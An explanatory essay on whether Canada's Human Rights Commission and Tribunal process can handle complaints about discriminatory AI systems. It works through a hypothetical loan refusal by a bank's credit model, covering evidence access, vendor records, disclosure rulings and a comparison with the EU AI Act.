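# Does Canada's model of commission investigation followed by a tribunal suit complaints about harm from AI systems?

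## How a federal discrimination complaint moves from commission to tribunal

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Human Rights Act* (1985) covers discrimination by banks, airlines, telephone companies and the federal government itself. The Canadian Human Rights Commission receives and screens complaints, may investigate them and tries to settle them, but it cannot decide whether anyone discriminated. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, a court-like body, makes that decision and can order remedies, but it hears only the complaints the Commission sends to it. The main alternative to this two-stage model is direct access, in which complainants file directly with a tribunal.

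In 2026, it became a practical question whether the two-stage model suits complaints about artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 June, the Chief Commissioner and two colleagues responded to Ottawa's new AI strategy in the Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Statement* (2026), writing that where AI does harm, "accessible and effective redress mechanisms must be in place". They did not say whether the Commission's complaint process is such a mechanism. The Senate's human rights committee studied AI between February and May that year, and the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* identifies both algorithmic discrimination and the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms.

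A dispute about an AI system tends to involve more organisations and records than a dispute about a prejudiced clerk. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. The vendor, often a separate company, built or supplies the system. Model logs record what the system received, which version ran, what it returned and what somebody then did with the result. Training data are the examples from which the system learned. An applicant whom the bank turns down normally sees none of this and knows only that they were refused, though they may suspect discrimination.

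A complaint system suits AI complaints to the extent that it meets four criteria. It must be able to obtain the evidence, especially the logs and training data held by deployers and vendors. It must finish while the loan or job still matters and before the deployer has replaced the model. People without lawyers must be able to use it. It must also repair harm to groups, because a faulty model is likely to treat everyone who resembles the complainant in the same way. These aims can conflict, because an investigation thorough enough to obtain the evidence may well be too slow to help the person who complained.

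### Who is covered, and for what

The Act applies only to organisations under federal jurisdiction. The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Discrimination complaints under federal jurisdiction* lists federal departments and agencies, banks, airlines and airports, telecommunications and broadcasting companies, railways and trucking firms that cross provincial borders, First Nation governments and a few others. Shops, restaurants, insurance companies, provincial governments and most private employers fall under provincial or territorial human rights agencies. This division has odd results for AI, since the Act covers a bank's lending model but not an insurer's pricing model, which may rest on very similar statistics.

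The Commission's list ends with any business that is "vital, essential or integral to the operation" of a federally regulated activity. That wording may or may not cover a vendor that supplies a bank with its credit model. A complainant can avoid the question at first by naming only the bank, but it comes up again when the Tribunal writes an order.

The Act must cover the organisation, and the harm must also be discrimination. The Act has thirteen prohibited grounds: race, colour, religion, national or ethnic origin, age, disability, genetic characteristics, sex, gender identity or expression, sexual orientation, family status, marital status, and a conviction for which the person has received a pardon or record suspension. Income and postal code are not among them. The complaint must also concern a practice that the Act prohibits, such as denying somebody a service customarily available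 to the public, treating them worse in providing it, or refusing to employ them. A practice can be discriminatory through the combined effect of several grounds, a provision that fits automated decisions rather well. A model that disadvantages older immigrant women can therefore be discriminatory even if it does not disadvantage all women or all immigrants.

Much of the harm people fear from AI falls outside the Canadian Human Rights Act. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, a cloned voice used to trick a pensioner out of their savings, and a generated summary that falsely describes someone as a criminal may do grave damage. But none is a discriminatory practice unless the complainant can tie the damage to a prohibited ground, even if the company behind the system is a bank or a telephone company.

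A narrower exclusion also applies to employers subject to the Employment Equity Act. The Commission may not deal with a hiring or employment-policy complaint against such an employer if the complaint rests solely on statistics showing that a group such as women is underrepresented in its workforce. A complaint about recruitment software would need other evidence, such as how the software ranked applicants.

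### Proving discrimination

Complainants must establish prima facie discrimination, meaning a case that succeeds unless the respondent (the organisation accused) answers it. The test comes from *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012), which the Supreme Court of Canada decided under British Columbia's human rights code. Federal courts also apply it to the federal Act. Complainants must show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. They need not show that it was the only factor or that anybody intended the result.

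*Moore* illustrates the test. Jeffrey Moore had severe dyslexia, and his family had to turn to a private school after his school district closed the centre that offered the intensive teaching he needed. This established a prima facie case because nobody disputed that dyslexia is a disability, he lost meaningful access to the education that every child in the province is entitled to, and his dyslexia was clearly a factor in that loss.

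The burden then moved to the district, which pleaded a budget crisis. The crisis was real, but the defence failed. The district had kept an outdoor education programme that cost about as much as the centre, and it had never assessed what else it could do for pupils like Moore, which a respondent must do before it can claim it had no choice.

The federal Act provides a similar defence. A service provider may show a bona fide (good faith) justification, and an employer may show a bona fide occupational requirement. Either must prove that accommodating the people affected would cause undue hardship, considering health, safety and cost. According to the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *About the Act*, the respondent must also show that the rule is rationally connected to its purpose and that it adopted the rule honestly believing it was necessary. These requirements apply whether the rule discriminates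 openly or only in its effects. Discrimination through effects matters more for AI, since few deployers would deliberately use race as a model input. A deployer that never looked for a less harmful model would seem to be in much the same position as Moore's school district.

### From the form to the Commission's decision

The Canadian Human Rights Commission's *Discrimination complaint rules* (2022) limit the narrative in a complaint form to three pages, or 10,000 characters online, with no links or attachments. A person without a lawyer can manage that, but a complainant who doesn't know how an AI system works internally can't explain it in the form, and the Commission allows amendments only in exceptional circumstances. New allegations must relate to the original complaint and rest on facts that the complainant could not reasonably have known when filing. Details of a model that a deployer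 reveals partway through the process would probably meet that condition. The Commission can also initiate a complaint itself if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is discriminating, which could matter where the people affected don't know that a model is involved.

Next comes screening. Section 41 of the Act obliges the Commission to deal with a complaint unless it appears that one of five grounds applies:

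- the complainant ought first to exhaust another grievance or review procedure that is reasonably available;
- a procedure under another federal statute would be more appropriate;
- the complaint is beyond the Commission's jurisdiction;
- the complaint is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith;
- the last of the events happened more than a year before the Commission received the complaint, and the Commission does not allow a longer period.

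Two of these matter particularly for AI complaints. A complaint about an automated decision often also concerns personal data, so the Commission could send it to a procedure under federal privacy law. The one-year limit runs from the event, so someone who learns eighteen months after a refusal that software made the decision has to ask for an extension.

The courts have limited the Commission's power to dismiss complaints early. In a case summarised in Law Times' *Commission's dismissal of complaint was unreasonable*, a bank called in the mortgage on a house where the owner was growing cannabis for medical reasons under a federal licence. The owner alleged disability discrimination. The Commission dismissed the complaint under section 41 because it considered that the bank was merely enforcing its contract. In *McIlvenna v. Bank of Nova Scotia* (2014), the Federal Court of Appeal overturned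 that outcome. It held that, without a proper investigation, such a dismissal is reasonable only if it is "plain and obvious" from the available material that the complaint will fail. A bank that says "the model applied the same criteria to everyone" is making a similar argument, and under *McIlvenna* that argument should not usually end a complaint before the Commission has investigated it.

If the complaint goes ahead, the respondent has 60 days to respond and the complainant has 60 days to reply. The Commission may also try to settle the matter. Mediation is voluntary and free, and usually takes half a day by video. The Commission can make it mandatory at any point, in which case it becomes conciliation under section 47. The conciliator cannot be the person who investigated the complaint, and cannot disclose what a party revealed without that party's consent. A deployer can therefore explain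 its model more frankly in conciliation than it would in public, but other people affected by the model may never hear the explanation. If the parties settle before a Tribunal hearing begins, the Commission approves or rejects the settlement under section 48, which sets no criteria for the decision. Either party or the Commission can have an approved settlement made an order of the Federal Court.

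Otherwise the Commission may appoint an investigator under section 43, who can obtain records and, with a judge's warrant, search premises. The investigator writes a report with a recommendation, and the parties comment on it. Under section 44, a commissioner then directs the complainant to another procedure, dismisses the complaint, or refers it to the Tribunal by asking for an inquiry. The Commission can also refer a complaint without waiting for a report, because section 49 of the Act permits referral "at any stage after the filing of a complaint".

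### When an inquiry is "warranted"

The Commission refers a complaint to the Tribunal if it is satisfied that an inquiry is warranted, given all the circumstances. It assesses whether there is enough evidence to justify an inquiry and does not decide who is right, so a referral does not mean that the Commission believes discrimination took place.

The case of John Ennis, a member of the Tobique First Nation, concerned how much evidence a complaint needs to reach the Tribunal. Ennis complained that the federal department for Indigenous affairs and the First Nation had left him without adequate housing on the reserve for over ten years. The investigator found serious conflicts in the evidence, thought the case needed expert witnesses and recommended referral, but the Commission dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence. A Federal Court judge set the dismissal aside, reasoning that complainants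 generally can't obtain or analyse the kind of information the department held, and that it was the Tribunal's job to resolve what was unclear.

In *Attorney General of Canada v. John Ennis and Tobique First Nation* (Gleason, 2021), a unanimous Federal Court of Appeal restored the Commission's dismissal of the complaint. The Commission decides whether there is enough evidence of a protected ground, of harm and of a link between them to justify a hearing, and a "mere possibility" of discrimination is not enough. It does not have to follow its investigator's recommendation. It also does not have to send a file back because more evidence might turn up, as long as the investigation was thorough enough and examined the critical evidence. Gleason's practical reason was that weak referrals use up the Tribunal's limited resources and make people with valid cases wait longer.

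This is an obstacle for AI complaints. The reasoning that the appeal court rejected applies to nearly everyone who suspects a model of bias, because the deployer or vendor holds the evidence of a link. But the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Ennis had not even given details of where he had been living, which he could have done without the government's help. The proviso about critical evidence also gives complainants some protection. If a model refused the loan, an investigator who never asked for the model logs probably did not examine the critical evidence.

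A dismissal is final unless the complainant obtains judicial review in the Federal Court, which asks only whether the Commission's decision was reasonable. Courts show similar deference when a respondent tries to block a referral. The Federal Court of Appeal has quoted the Supreme Court's test for those cases, which is whether there is "a reasonable basis in law or on the evidence" for the Commission's conclusion. The Commission's judgment therefore usually stands whether it dismisses or refers a complaint, so a great deal depends on how well its staff understand the evidence.

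### The Tribunal's inquiry and its remedies

After a referral, the Tribunal's chairperson assigns one member to the case, or three if it is complex. The parties present their evidence afresh, and the Tribunal can compel witnesses and documents much as a superior court can. It may accept evidence that a court would exclude, except privileged material such as a lawyer's advice. Tribunal members must have experience and expertise in human rights, and the government must consider the need for knowledge of pay equity among them when making appointments. The Act has no similar requirement for statistics or software, so in an AI case the Tribunal will have to rely largely on witnesses for technical understanding.

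Those witnesses have to be paid, and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Before you begin* tells complainants that a winner cannot recover legal costs from the loser. It also says that many parties represent themselves, and warns that cases alleging that a whole system is discriminatory could take years. The Commission is a party to every case and must take whatever position it considers to be in the public interest. Sometimes it presents evidence throughout the case, and sometimes it does not take part at all. For a complainant facing a bank's lawyers and data scientists, how much the Commission participates may matter as much as its decision to refer the complaint.

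If the complaint succeeds, section 53 of the Act allows the Tribunal to order the respondent to:

- stop the practice and take measures, in consultation with the Commission, to redress it or prevent it from happening again;
- give the victim the opportunity or service that it denied;
- pay lost wages, the extra cost of finding the service elsewhere, and expenses;
- pay up to $20,000 for pain and suffering;
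- pay up to a further $20,000 if it discriminated wilfully or recklessly.

The two ceilings do not limit compensation for wages or expenses, but the sums for a refused loan or a lost interview will often be modest and would matter little to a large bank. An order to change a practice is the stronger tool, because it is a systemic remedy that changes matters for everyone affected. With such an order, the Tribunal could require a bank to correct a lending model or stop using it. In employment cases, the Tribunal cannot remove someone who accepted the job in good faith, even if software wrongly rejected another applicant.

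The Commission can enforce an order by filing a certified copy with the Federal Court, which makes it an order of that court. The order binds only the person the Tribunal found to have discriminated. If the bank is the only respondent, the Tribunal can make the bank change its model, but it cannot make the vendor repair the copies sold to other lenders.

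## A worked complaint about a bank's lending model, and who can obtain the evidence

Nadia, a hypothetical complainant, was born abroad and has lived in Canada for four years. She applies to a bank for a $15,000 loan, and the bank (the deployer) runs her application through a credit model that it licenses from a vendor. Within minutes the bank refuses her in a letter that mentions only her credit profile. Nadia suspects that the model disadvantages people of foreign origin, and she files a complaint alleging discrimination on the ground of national or ethnic origin.

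### What the approval figures show

Suppose that over the past year the model assessed 1,000 applicants of Canadian origin and 1,000 of foreign origin. The bank approved 600 (60%) of the applicants of Canadian origin and 420 (42%) of those of foreign origin. An applicant of foreign origin was therefore 70% as likely to get a loan as one of Canadian origin (42 ÷ 60 = 0.70). With this many applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

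The bank would reply that recent immigrants may earn less or owe more, which matters to any lender. An analyst can test that explanation by comparing applicants with similar incomes and debts. Suppose there are 400 such applicants in each group, and the bank approved 58% of those of Canadian origin (232 people) and 50% of those of foreign origin (200 people). The gap falls to 8 points and the ratio rises to 0.86. Income and debt apparently explain a good part of the original difference, but not all of it.

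Establishing an 8-point gap takes many records. If the model treated the two groups of 400 alike, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With only 100 similar applicants in each group, it would occur about a quarter of the time, and the bank could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. An investigator who samples a few dozen files is therefore unlikely to learn much.

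The analyst also has to decide which characteristics to match. Suppose the model gives weight to the length of an applicant's Canadian credit history. If the analyst compares only people with equally long histories, the gap may disappear. That would not clear the bank, because a short Canadian history may be how foreign origin leads to a refusal. Under the *Moore* test, Nadia has to show only that her origin was a factor in the refusal. The bank would then have to prove that it needs this measure and could not avoid its effects without undue hardship.

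Group figures must also connect to Nadia's own refusal. Alexi's *Statistical evidence is useful, relevant and probative*, a note from a legal research company, quotes the Tribunal's position in *Dhanjal v. Air Canada* that statistics help to prove discrimination when they reveal a disparity in a certain kind of decision, such as hiring or promotion. But they must relate directly to the decision in the complaint. A low approval rate across all the bank's products would be weak evidence for Nadia if a different model handled her loan.

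Nadia can't calculate any of these figures. She knows only about her own application and refusal, not how many people applied, what they earned, what their ethnic origins were or whom the bank approved. The bank may not know applicants' ethnic origins either, since a lender has little reason to record them. Someone would then have to survey past applicants or infer their origins from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

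### The records behind each question

Nadia's case involves several factual questions, and they need different records:

- **Did the model decide?** The model log for her application should settle this, if it includes the cut-off the bank applied and whether an employee reviewed the result.
- **Which model was it?** Vendors update their products, so she needs the version number and the bank's settings on the day of the refusal.
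- **Did the groups fare differently?** This takes the logs for all 2,000 applicants, plus information about their origin.
- **Did similar applicants fare differently?** The logs must also include the input features, such as income, debt and credit history.
- **Where does the difference come from?** The training data may hold the answer. A model that learned from loans approved by past employees can reproduce those employees' prejudices.
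- **Did the bank or the vendor look for a problem?** Validation tests show whether either of them compared results by origin or tried a less harmful model, which bears on the bank's defence.
- **Would a different fact have changed the result?** Someone has to rerun the same version on Nadia's application with one input changed, for example with twelve years of Canadian credit history in place of four.

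The last test is the most direct, but if national origin is not among the model's inputs, the analyst cannot change it and see whether the score changes. The analyst can change only features that tend to accompany foreign origin, and must separately show that they do accompany it.

### What an investigator can compel

An investigator would normally start by writing to the bank. The Canadian Human Rights Commission's complaint rules require both parties to cooperate, and if the bank ignores a deadline or a direction, the Commission can proceed without further notice to it. That puts little pressure on the bank, because without its records the file contains little beyond Nadia's suspicion. Her complaint form includes her signed consent for the bank and third parties to release documents related to the complaint. This removes an objection based on her privacy, but it doesn't compel anyone to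 release documents and doesn't cover the other applicants.

Under the current text of section 43 of the Act, an investigator can compel documents only while searching premises under a warrant. To get the warrant, the investigator must satisfy a Federal Court judge, on oath, that there are reasonable grounds to believe the premises contain relevant evidence. The judge can issue it without hearing from the bank. Once inside, the investigator may require anyone there to produce books or other documents for inspection or copying. Section 43 contains no separate power to order a company to send in its records by a given date.

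Cabinet can make regulations about how investigators work, which might in principle fill that gap. The Government of Canada's *Immigration Investigation Regulations* (1980) deal with complaints against the immigration authorities, so they would not help with a complaint about a bank.

Obstructing an investigator is an offence with a fine of up to $50,000. But a prosecution needs the consent of the Attorney General of Canada and must begin within a year, and ignoring a letter is less clearly obstruction than blocking a search. Under section 58 of the Act, if an investigator requires information and an interested person objects, the Commission may ask the Federal Court to settle the matter, and the court may take any action it considers appropriate. If a vendor refuses to reveal its training data, the Commission could apply to the court under this section, but Nadia could not.

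The closest precedent for searching a vendor's premises is the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Sun Life Assurance Co. of Canada* (1990). Betty Abraham, a stenographer at the Bank of Montreal, complained that the bank had discriminated against her by denying her disability benefits. The bank said Sun Life, an outside insurer, ran the benefits plan and had rejected her claim. Sun Life refused to show the investigator her file, arguing that it was independent of the bank and that provincial law governed insurance. The investigator obtained a warrant, but a judge quashed it.

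The appeal court restored the warrant. It reasoned that the complaint was against the bank, over which Parliament has authority, and did not accuse Sun Life of anything. The court said it would be "unduly artificial" to separate the bank's decision to buy the policy from the way the insurer administered it. An investigator could apply the same reasoning to a bank that buys a credit model and lets the vendor operate it, even if the vendor itself does not come under the Act.

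The analogy is incomplete, however. Sun Life was deciding claims under one bank's plan, and the investigator wanted only the complainant's file. A vendor's training data may come from many lenders and describe millions of other people. The search was also slow, since Abraham complained in November 1986 and the court did not restore the warrant until March 1990. A vendor might well replace its model several times in that period.

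A Canadian warrant also does not authorise a search of a data centre in Virginia. The investigator could search the bank's Toronto office and ask an employee there to download the vendor's records, but section 43 refers to premises, books and documents, and does not specify whether documents include data stored elsewhere that a computer on the premises can access. Canada's Competition Act expressly lets an authorised searcher use a computer on the premises to search data available to it. Without similar wording in section 43, what the investigator can get probably depends on what the bank's employees can ordinarily open. Those employees can probably retrieve the bank's own decision logs wherever the vendor stores them, but they are much less likely to have access to the training data.

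### What the parties see of the investigation

Even if the investigator obtains everything, Nadia may see only a summary. Umesh Pathak accused the Royal Bank of discrimination in the case that led to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Canada (Human Rights Commission) v. Pathak* (1995). The investigator recommended dismissing his complaint, and the Commission agreed after reading the report and Pathak's reply. Pathak applied for judicial review and asked for every document the investigator had relied on. The court refused. The Commission may decide on the report alone, and since nothing in Pathak's application cast doubt on the report's accuracy or completeness, the court assumed it summarised the evidence faithfully.

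That assumption is risky for a technical report. An investigator might write that the model "does not use national origin", which could be true and still overlook the effect of credit history. Nadia could point that out without the underlying data. But if the investigator had matched the applicants badly or used the wrong version of the model, Nadia might have no way of noticing. After *Pathak*, her best course would be to challenge specific gaps in the report and explain why the logs are relevant to them.

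If the Commission refers the complaint, Nadia's access to evidence improves. Under the Government of Canada's *Canadian Human Rights Tribunal Rules of Procedure, 2021* (2021), if the Commission takes part in the inquiry, it must list every document it holds that relates to the facts, the issues or the orders sought, and give the other parties copies of those that are not privileged. If it does not take part, the rule does not automatically entitle Nadia to the records its investigator collected, and she has to get them from the bank herself.

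Conciliation remains confidential at the Tribunal, and the conciliator cannot testify there. But the bank should not be able to withhold existing records because it mentioned them in settlement talks. The bank still has the logs, and the Tribunal's ordinary disclosure rules still apply to them.

### Disclosure between Nadia and the bank

Both sides must disclose their cases and documents before a Tribunal hearing. Nadia sets out her facts, the link between her origin and the refusal, the orders she wants and the documents she holds. The bank responds with its position, the facts behind any justification and its own list of related documents. It then gives her copies of the listed documents, except those it claims are privileged. The duty to disclose continues, so if the bank later finds a forgotten validation report, it must add the report to its list.

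When the parties disagree about disclosure, the test is whether a document is "arguably relevant", meaning rationally connected to the facts, issues or remedies in the case. The threshold is low, but a request can still fail if it is speculative or disproportionate. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal applied this test in *Chow v. The Toronto-Dominion Bank* (2026). Alden Chow alleged discrimination in three dealings with a branch, which began when an employee questioned his identity because he looked younger than his recorded age. He had already won an order for records of how the bank had handled his complaint. He then asked for more of these records and for seven resources mentioned in the bank's guide to unconscious bias.

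The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal refused both requests. The bank said it had never conducted an internal investigation and had nothing more to disclose, and the Tribunal cannot order a party to produce documents that do not exist. The resources concerned the quality of staff training, which was not in dispute. To avoid the same result, Nadia would have to make the model's design and testing an explicit issue from the start. A validation report would then concern why she was refused, whereas the training materials Chow requested were at best background to his refusal.

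The wording of the Commission's referral can also restrict what she obtains. Amit Arora, a former railway employee, complained about a long series of events, including better treatment of white colleagues. The Commission referred only one of them, a dispute over removing a camera pole from the roof of a truck. In *Arora v. Canadian National Railway Company* (2025), before the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, he sought 21 broad categories of documents, including records of 74 speeding infractions to compare with his own treatment. The Tribunal refused because the documents concerned allegations that the Commission had excluded. The Commission had written that the excluded events remained relevant as context, but that did not bind the Tribunal.

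This could decide an AI complaint. If the Commission refers "the refusal of Nadia's loan" and excludes her allegation about other applicants, the bank will cite *Arora* and argue that the other applicants' logs are outside the scope of the case. Nadia can reasonably answer that Arora's colleagues had been through separate events under various supervisors, whereas the same model assessed her and the other 1,999 applicants with the same calculations, so their results are evidence of how it treated her. The Tribunal accepts that systemic evidence can be relevant when it helps explain the individual dispute. Still, Nadia would be much safer if the Commission's referral named the model and its effect on applicants of foreign origin.

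A rerun of the model is harder to obtain than existing records. In *Loboda v. Canadian National Railway Company* (2021), a ruling about an employee's medical and insurance files, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal repeated that it cannot order a party to create new documents for disclosure. A new score for an altered application looks like a new document. The bank may argue that a spreadsheet combining 2,000 logs is one too, but the better view is surely that exporting existing records only copies them.

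Nadia might instead ask for access to the model so that her own expert could run it. At a hearing, the Tribunal can compel the production of "documents and things", which arguably include a working copy of the software. The bank also has a reason to run the test voluntarily. If she establishes prima facie discrimination, the bank has to prove its justification, which will be difficult if it never examined what happens when credit history counts for less. But the bank bears this burden only late in the process, after she has assembled a case without the test.

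### Evidence from the vendor

The Tribunal has less power over a vendor that is not a party to the complaint. In the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Warman v. Harrison* (2006), Richard Warman wanted an outsider to produce documents about online pseudonyms to prove who had written certain messages. The Tribunal held that it could not order documents from someone who was neither a party nor a witness. British Columbia's human rights tribunal, however, can order disclosure from a person or organisation outside the complaint, according to Courthouse Libraries BC's *BC Human Rights Tribunal* (2024).

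Nadia would therefore have to call somebody from the vendor as a witness. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Summons Request Form* (2024) covers witnesses who helped to create or manage a "policy or process", which should include the engineer responsible for a credit model. It also has space to list documents the witness should bring. But the witness normally brings them to the hearing, and an expert would need them months earlier. In a ruling of the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal (2024), Zia Rehman already had a summons for a representative of the telephone company Telus, but he still asked for the company's phone records in advance, less than three weeks before the hearing.

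The timing also conflicts with the Tribunal's rules on evidence. Under the *Canadian Human Rights Tribunal Rules of Procedure, 2021* (2021), as published in the Canada Gazette, a party may introduce a document only if it disclosed the document beforehand and filed it at least 30 days before the hearing. The Tribunal can relax its rules to reach a fair decision, and could adjourn to give an expert time to study what the engineer brought, but each adjournment would add to the delay. If the engineer lives in another country, the summons may not work at all. Even a superior court ordinarily has to ask a foreign court to compel someone abroad, and the Tribunal's powers over witnesses are no greater.

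Two other routes might produce the evidence sooner. Nadia could ask the Tribunal to add the vendor as a respondent, which would subject it to the full disclosure rules. The vendor would probably object that it is not under federal jurisdiction, or that it did not itself provide the loan service. Alternatively, she could ask the Tribunal to order the bank to request the material from the vendor. In *Gordon Ledoux v. Gambler First Nation* (2017), the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal gave a respondent four weeks to use its best efforts to provide information, including by asking the federal government for material the respondent did not hold. Such an order would be most useful if the bank's contract lets it audit the model, because otherwise the vendor can refuse.

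The prospects for each kind of evidence are roughly these:

| Evidence | Usual holder | During the Commission's investigation | At the Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of Nadia's application | Bank | Investigator can request it, or search for it with a warrant | Bank must disclose it |
| Logs of other applicants | Bank | Same powers, but Nadia may see only the investigator's summary | Bank must disclose them if the referral is wide enough and the request is proportionate |
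| Model version and input features | Bank and vendor | Warrant can cover the bank, and probably a vendor's premises in Canada | Bank discloses what it holds; a vendor witness can supply the rest |
| Training data | Vendor | Warrant might work in Canada; doubtful for servers abroad | Summons to a witness, or an order that the bank ask for the data |
| Validation tests | Bank or vendor | Same as for the model version | Bank must disclose its own tests, especially if it pleads justification |
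| Rerun with one input changed | Whoever operates the model | Investigator can ask, but section 43 has no express power to require it | Tribunal cannot order new documents; access to the model is arguable |

### Logs that disappear

A legal power to obtain logs doesn't help if the bank has already deleted them. The Commission's rules require the parties to preserve all material related to a complaint, including electronic information, until the Commission's process ends. But Nadia has a year to file, and the bank has no particular reason to keep her log until it hears of her complaint. The rule doesn't bind the vendor unless she has named it as a respondent. It also stops applying when the Commission's process ends, which is when a referred complaint goes to the Tribunal. At the Tribunal, the bank must disclose what it holds and would risk serious consequences if it destroyed evidence, but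 a specific order to preserve the model would be safer.

The records may have to survive for a long time. Chow's complaint spent four years at the Commission before the referral. In a much older case before the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, the complaint dated from September 2009, the Commission referred it in March 2012, and the hearing was due to start in October 2025. Keeping a table of scores for sixteen years is easy enough, but rerunning a model after that long also requires somebody to have kept the right version and the software it depends on.

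Under federal private-sector privacy law, companies are supposed to dispose of personal information they no longer need, but also to keep information used in a decision long enough for the person to obtain access to it. Nadia can make an access request herself before she complains. This costs little and may get her a copy of her own data, though not other people's logs. If she also writes to the bank at that time, naming the model, the version and the date, the bank will find it harder to claim later that it deleted the records innocently.

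When a party says that records are missing, the Tribunal can question how that party searched for them. In *Heddle v. Canada Post Corporation*, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal directed the postal service to explain what it had done to find records and gave it a second chance to file sworn evidence. Nadia could seek similar evidence about when the bank deleted its logs and who authorised the deletion. The Tribunal may infer that the missing records would have hurt the bank's case, but as it explained in Arora's case, it draws such inferences only after the evidence is in. That inference might help to prove discrimination, but it would not show how to repair the model.

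### Trade secrets and other people's data

The bank and the vendor would probably object that the model is a trade secret. At the Tribunal, this objection should affect who may see the evidence more than whether it is disclosed at all, because commercial secrecy alone does not make a document privileged in Canadian law. Documents exchanged before the hearing are not public, and as the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal explained in *Loboda*, the recipient is bound by an undertaking to use them only for that case. Breaking the undertaking can be contempt of court.

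Once a document becomes an exhibit, the public can normally see it. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal can restrict access under section 52 if, for example, there is a real and substantial risk that disclosure would cause undue hardship and this outweighs the public interest in an open inquiry. In *K.L. v Canada Post Corporation*, the Tribunal replaced names with initials and withheld locations more specific than the province. In Nadia's case, it might seal the credit model's features and their weights but let her expert examine them. If it sealed too much, other borrowers and lenders could not learn from the case which feature caused the harm.

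A complaint against the government is more difficult because officials can object to disclosure under the Canada Evidence Act, which protects national security, cabinet secrets and certain other public interests. When Marc Lemire sought a summons for Bell Canada in a separate case, the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal held that such an objection could prevent a party from obtaining information, not just from using it as evidence. A traveller who complained about a border-screening model could therefore face an obstacle that Nadia would not.

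The other applicants' financial details need protection too. Arora's request failed partly because it covered his colleagues' personal lives and finances. Nadia can narrow hers by asking for records without names or account numbers, and only from the period in which the bank used the relevant version of the model. She still needs each person's origin or a reasonable estimate of it, and removing too many details would make it impossible to compare similar applicants. The best compromise is probably to have an expert examine the records under a confidentiality order. The bank is also entitled to information about Nadia's own income and debts if they bear on why it refused her.

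### The cost of an expert

Someone then has to analyse the data. At the Tribunal, an expert must sign a report setting out their qualifications and expected testimony, and owes the Tribunal a duty of impartiality. As an illustration, if cleaning the logs, matching applicants and examining the model took 100 hours at $300 an hour, the bill would be $30,000. That is twice the loan Nadia wanted and more than the $20,000 limit on compensation for her pain and suffering. Because winners do not recover legal costs, she might well have to pay it herself even if she won.

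The Commission could make the greatest difference here. It can hire one expert, present the expert's evidence in the public interest and use what it learns in later complaints about the same model. But it has to decide to take part early enough for the expert to shape the disclosure requests. If an investigator asks for the wrong logs in the first year, the expert may have nothing to analyse in the fourth.

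### If the model screened job applicants

If the bank used similar software for hiring, section 40.1 of the Act would be relevant. It bars employment complaints based "solely on statistical information" about the underrepresentation of four designated groups: women, Indigenous peoples, people with disabilities and members of visible minorities. It does not apply to Nadia's complaint, which is about a loan.

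The bar blocks fewer hiring complaints than the phrase suggests. Suppose visible minorities hold 12% of the bank's jobs but make up 20% of the qualified workforce. A complaint based only on those two figures would fall under the bar. But if software passes 60% of white applicants and 42% of visible-minority applicants, those figures measure how it selects people, not who already works at the bank. A bank could argue that the distinction is artificial, since unequal selection eventually produces underrepresentation. An applicant who adds evidence of their own ranking and rejection no longer relies solely on statistics. A complaint about age or religion falls outside the bar because neither defines a designated group.

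Employment equity law creates two further limits. The Commission may decline a complaint about an employer's general hiring policy if it believes the employer's equity plan already deals adequately with the matter. The Tribunal can order the bank to correct discriminatory software, but not to set hiring goals with a timetable.

Finding out that software was involved is likely to be the greater difficulty. MacDonald (2026), in *Using AI-powered recruitment platforms can compound your liability for discrimination*, describes a composite job applicant with multiple sclerosis who requests an accommodation and receives an automated rejection eleven minutes later. The timing is suspicious and is non-statistical evidence, but he cannot prove that AI rejected him. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose whether they use AI to screen applicants. MacDonald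 points out that the disclosure does not tell the applicant why he was rejected or whether anyone tested the system. The requirement would not help someone applying for a job at a bank, because provincial employment standards do not govern federally regulated employers.

### How the European Union's rules differ

Unlike section 43, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to prepare documents in advance and provides a route to technical testing. Under Article 77, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can obtain documentation that the Act requires companies to create or keep, where they need it for their work. These bodies include equality bodies broadly comparable to the Canadian Human Rights Commission. If the documents are not enough to tell whether someone has infringed those rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority, which polices AI products, to organise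 a test of the system. The test could include the rerun that the Canadian Tribunal cannot readily order.

If Nadia brought her complaint in the EU, it would concern a high-risk system, because the AI Act classifies credit-scoring models that way. The vendor's location would also matter less, since the Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market whether or not they are established there (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Enforcing the Act against a company with no European office may still be hard, but the duty to provide documents does not depend on where the server is.

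The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments in force since July 2026, complicates this. The European Commission proposed that equality bodies send a reasoned request for documents to the market surveillance authority, which would get them from the vendor or deployer if it did not already have them. Mondaq reported that an opinion on the proposal supported closer cooperation between the two authorities but called for clearer roles for each. A market surveillance authority with technical staff might ask for better evidence than an equality body would, but it could also be slow or have other priorities.

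In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note*, Ireland's human rights and equality commission (IHREC) welcomed the broad approach to documents and mandatory cooperation in separate draft guidance on the article, but warned that several passages could unduly narrow the powers in practice.

There may also be little documentation to obtain for now. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the amendments delay the rules for high-risk systems. Vendors of credit models now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, including with the duties to keep technical documentation and logs. The amendments also widen the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary. That addresses a problem in Nadia's case, because a bank that may lawfully use data on ethnic origin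 for testing has less excuse for not knowing its approval rates by ethnic group.

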